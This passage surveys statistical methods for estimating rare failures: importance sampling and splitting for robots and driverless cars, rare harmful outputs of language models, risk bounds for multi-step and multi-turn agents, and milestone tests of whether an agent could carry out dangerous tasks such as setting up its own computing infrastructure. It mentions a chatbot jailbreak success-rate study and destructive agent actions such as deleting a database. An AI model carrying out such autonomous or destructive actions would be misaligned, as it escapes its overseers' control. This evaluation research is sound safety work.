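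Most systems don't have such obvious stages, so the tester needs a score for how close a situation is to failure. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn this score from examples of failures and normal cases, then set each threshold so that about a tenth of the runs pass it. They compared their method with an existing one by estimating how often small random changes to images of handwritten digits made a network misread them. Ordinary sampling had put the average rate at 0.403%. Five versions of their score gave between 0.402% and 0.403%, while the existing method gave 0.96% because a badly set threshold made it count too many cases as failures.

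The study also proves that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability along the path that the thresholds define. The theorem doesn't limit how far the estimate can fall below the true probability, which is the more dangerous error.

### When the test misses a kind of failure

Suppose the robot can also fall because its brakes lock as it approaches the stairs, which happens 3 times in 100,000. The true failure rate is then 4 in 100,000, but the tester knows only about drifting.

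The tester's importance sampling makes drifting more likely but doesn't change how likely the brakes are to lock. In 10,000 runs, there is a 74% chance that the brakes never lock. The estimate is then still about 1 in 100,000, a quarter of the true rate, and the standard error that the tester calculates from the runs is still about 5.6%, although the real one is 137%. If the brakes lock once, that run has a weight of 1, over 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary fall, and the estimate jumps to 11 in 100,000.

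Splitting fails differently, because its first round keeps only the runs in which the robot drifts ($F_1$) and discards those in which the brakes lock while the robot is moving straight ahead. More runs don't help, because the formula is valid only if every failure passes through $F_1$.

Testers often check the weights in their sample and treat similar weights as a sign that the estimate is sound. Yang and colleagues warn that a sample can do very well on this check while missing a whole group of failures, because failures that never appear in the sample contribute no weights. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) combines several altered simulators so that different ones can cover different kinds of failure. That reduces the risk, but none of the simulators is certain to find the locked brakes.

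### Faster driving tests

In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues used importance sampling to test driverless cars. Most simulated miles are uneventful, so they trained the surrounding cars to make dangerous manoeuvres at the few moments when these could lead to a crash, and to drive normally otherwise. They then weighted the results to correct the crash rate for the extra danger. Uneventful moments also far outnumbered useful ones in the training data, so the researchers removed them and joined up the critical moments. They reported that the method evaluated cars between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulated driving. They also used it with a real car on test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic.

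The weights depend on how often real drivers make each manoeuvre. If the traffic model makes dangerous cut-ins half as common as they really are, the estimated rate of crashes from them will also be about half the true rate. Faster testing reduces random error but doesn't correct mistakes in the traffic model.

### Rare outputs of language models

A language model chooses each token partly at random, so the same request can lead to a harmless answer millions of times and a destructive one once. Finding a destructive answer shows that it is possible, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) stresses that this is different from estimating how probable it is.

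Yang and colleagues apply importance sampling by training a copy of the model to produce the unwanted output more often. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original so that it doesn't learn a single unnatural way of producing the output. They tested this on 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2. Most events were the appearance of a particular token in a short text. These are poor examples of real harm, but their true probabilities can be calculated. The model assigns the token a probability at every step, even when the token isn't sampled, so every sampled text helps estimate the probability of an event that may never occur in the sample.

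The table gives the number of texts needed for 95% of repeated estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value. The last column includes the computation used to train the copy.

| Event in GPT-2 Small | Probability | Ordinary sampling | Trained copy | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token in 50 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 92.4 million | 1,103 | 949 times less |
| Three tokens in a fixed order | $1.25 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times less |
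| Three tokens in any order | $3.72 \times 10^{-6}$ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times less |
| Three common tokens in any order | 0.0066 | 455 | 256 | 146 times more |

The first row is an average over ten events. The savings are large for very rare and simple events, but they shrink when the output can arise in several ways, because the copy has to cover all of them. A real failure, such as deleting a company's database, can probably arise in many more ways than three words can.

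Other methods have been tested on behaviour closer to real harms, but on less rare events. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made harmful answers more likely by shifting a model's internal activations. For most requests, their estimates from 1,000 answers agreed with a count from 10,000 ordinary ones. Yang and colleagues point out that this method needs examples of the harmful behaviour. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) make repeated small edits to a text and accept or reject each one. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, this approach found no cases of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea behind splitting. They devote more of the sampling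 to half-finished texts that seem to be heading for the event, judging this from the model's internal activations without training a second model.

SCARCE estimates how often a chatbot's users would obtain forbidden content. Its estimates differed by 2.6% on average from a reference count, but the reference itself was uncertain by about 28%, so the comparison can't show that the method is accurate to 2.6%. The method also has to correct for harmless answers that its scoring flags and harmful ones that it misses. When the researchers changed the style of attack and kept the old correction, the error was about 42%. Recalculating the correction reduced the error to 2.9%, but this required labelled examples of the new attack, which a developer may not have in advance.

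### Certificates for agents that take many steps

A long task gives an agent many chances to fail. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) starts with the simplest upper limit on this risk, the sum of the risks of the steps. If three steps each fail 1% of the time, at least one fails in no more than 3% of runs, however the failures are related. If all three fail on the same inputs, the figure is only 1%. But related failures increase the risk when the three steps are safeguards and harm occurs only if all of them fail. The safeguards would all fail once in a million runs if their failures were unrelated, but once in a hundred if they failed on the same inputs. In the paper's experiments, the steps tended to fail together because some inputs were hard for every model.

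Multiplying the chances that each turn is safe can give a sharper limit. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) starts with a lower limit on the chance that a model answers one message safely. If that chance is at least 99.9% at every turn, a 100-turn conversation stays safe with probability at least $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. The turns don't have to be independent, but the 99.9% minimum has to hold after every possible safe conversation and for every message the attacker is allowed to send. This is much harder to establish than an average of 99.9%.

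*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. Complete successes are too rare to count, so evaluators divide the task into milestones and start the agent at each one. Suppose the agent fails all ten tests at each of four milestones. If every milestone has the same success probability $p$, the chance of 40 failures is $(1-p)^{40}$. This chance is 2.5% when $p = 0.088$, so 0.088 is the upper limit on $p$ at 97.5% confidence. At that limit, the agent could pass all four milestones in a row with probability $0.088^4$, or about 6 in 100,000.

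The risk over a longer campaign depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. If each failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. Such a run could begin at $B-3$ places among $B$ attempts, so the chance of completing the task is at most $(B-3)\,p^4$. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a more exact computer calculation raises the number to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, as it can when it is able to save its work, the same 40 tests are enough to show that the chance stays below 1% for only up to 10 attempts.

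The calculation assumes that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in use than in the tests, whatever has happened before. Suppose the agent starts 1% of campaigns with a useful piece of information and passes every milestone in those, but passes none in the rest. Tests from a fresh start would show a 1% success rate at each milestone. For two milestones, multiplying gives 1 in 10,000, but the true chance of passing both is 1 in 100. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that the tests can't check this assumption, and cite earlier evidence that milestone tests can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

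### Checks that need no correct answer

Testers can count failures only if they recognise them, which can be impossible when an agent knows more than they do or when the true value of a situation is unknown. A consistency check avoids this problem by comparing the agent's answers to related questions. For example, a chess position with no castling rights has exactly the same value as its mirror image. If an agent's estimates for the two differ by $d$, at least one is wrong by $d/2$ or more, and the tester doesn't need to know which.

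In 2023, Lukas Fluri and colleagues applied such checks to Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero. They reflected and rotated positions, swapped the two colours, compared positions before and after a forced move, and checked whether the estimate stayed about the same after the program's own recommended move. Both programs failed each of the four kinds of check in some positions.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave similar checks to six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two evaluations counted as consistent if they differed by at most the value of three pawns. On mirrored positions, the best model was consistent in 76% of 500 pairs. When the researchers rotated pawnless positions by 180 degrees, no model was consistent in more than 10.6% of pairs. The models often called the rotated positions illegal, and in 818 answers the reason they gave was that one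 side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour.

These failures show that the models' evaluations depended on how the position was written down. They don't show how newer models would do, and five of the six models answered without extended reasoning. The test positions were also unusual, because the researchers made random moves and then removed the pawns. In 223 of the turned pairs, the original position still had castling rights, so the two positions were only approximately equal in value, although Stockfish rated them within 0.8 pawns of each other.

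Hu and colleagues describe a study in which Stockfish became much more consistent when it searched more deeply, and the inconsistencies disappeared beyond a certain depth for each position. But a consistent agent can still be wrong. A Go program that overrates a surrounded ring of stones will probably overrate its mirror image by the same amount, so comparing the two evaluations won't reveal the error.

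### Tests assume a known mix of situations

The most general objection to failure rates is that they are averages over situations, and nobody knows how often each situation will occur. He and colleagues define the remaining risk as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[f(x)]$$

where $x$ is a situation with everything that happens in it, $P$ is the distribution of situations in real use, and $f(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A simulator replaces $P$ with an estimate.

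Suppose a car crashes once in 10,000 trips on ice and once in 10 million trips otherwise. If ice affects 0.1% of simulated trips but 2% of real ones, the crash rate is about 2 in 10 million in simulation and 21 in 10 million on real roads. Simulating a billion more trips with the same share of ice would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about ten times too low.

Real driving draws situations from the real distribution, but many of them aren't independent. Suppose 1,000 cars drive in one city for 100 days without a crash, for a total of 100,000 days of driving. If these were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 3 in 100,000. But if the danger is a kind of weather or a power cut that affects every car at once, the fleet has had only 100 independent chances to meet it. Such a day could then occur as often as 3 days in 100 under the same rule.

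He and colleagues reply that testers should treat parts of the environment differently depending on whether they respond to the car. Rain doesn't depend on how the car drives, so testers can take its frequency from weather records. People may react to the car, for instance by stepping in front of it once they learn that it always stops. For these reactions, He and colleagues suggest assuming the worst behaviour that law and common sense allow. This assumption covers opponents who look for weaknesses, like the trained adversaries that beat KataGo, but the resulting failure rate may be far higher than the rate in ordinary use.

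Testers can also report a separate failure rate for each condition without assuming how often each occurs. With the two rates above, anyone can work out the risk for a city with more ice, and no mix of the two conditions can have a crash rate above 1 in 10,000. Similarly, the chatbot study measures how often attacks succeed, between about 5% and 25% of the time, and multiplies that rate by an assumed share of users who attack. Readers can change that share, and raising it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 makes the risk ten times higher.

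Neither reply covers a condition that no one has listed. However, I. J. Good published a way to estimate how much is missing in 1953, and credited it to Alan Turing. If 12 kinds of situation have each occurred exactly once in 10,000 independent trips, the chance that the next trip brings a kind never seen before is about 12 in 10,000. A developer can use this figure to decide whether a test has run long enough to cover most of the situations that occur, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the unseen ones are.
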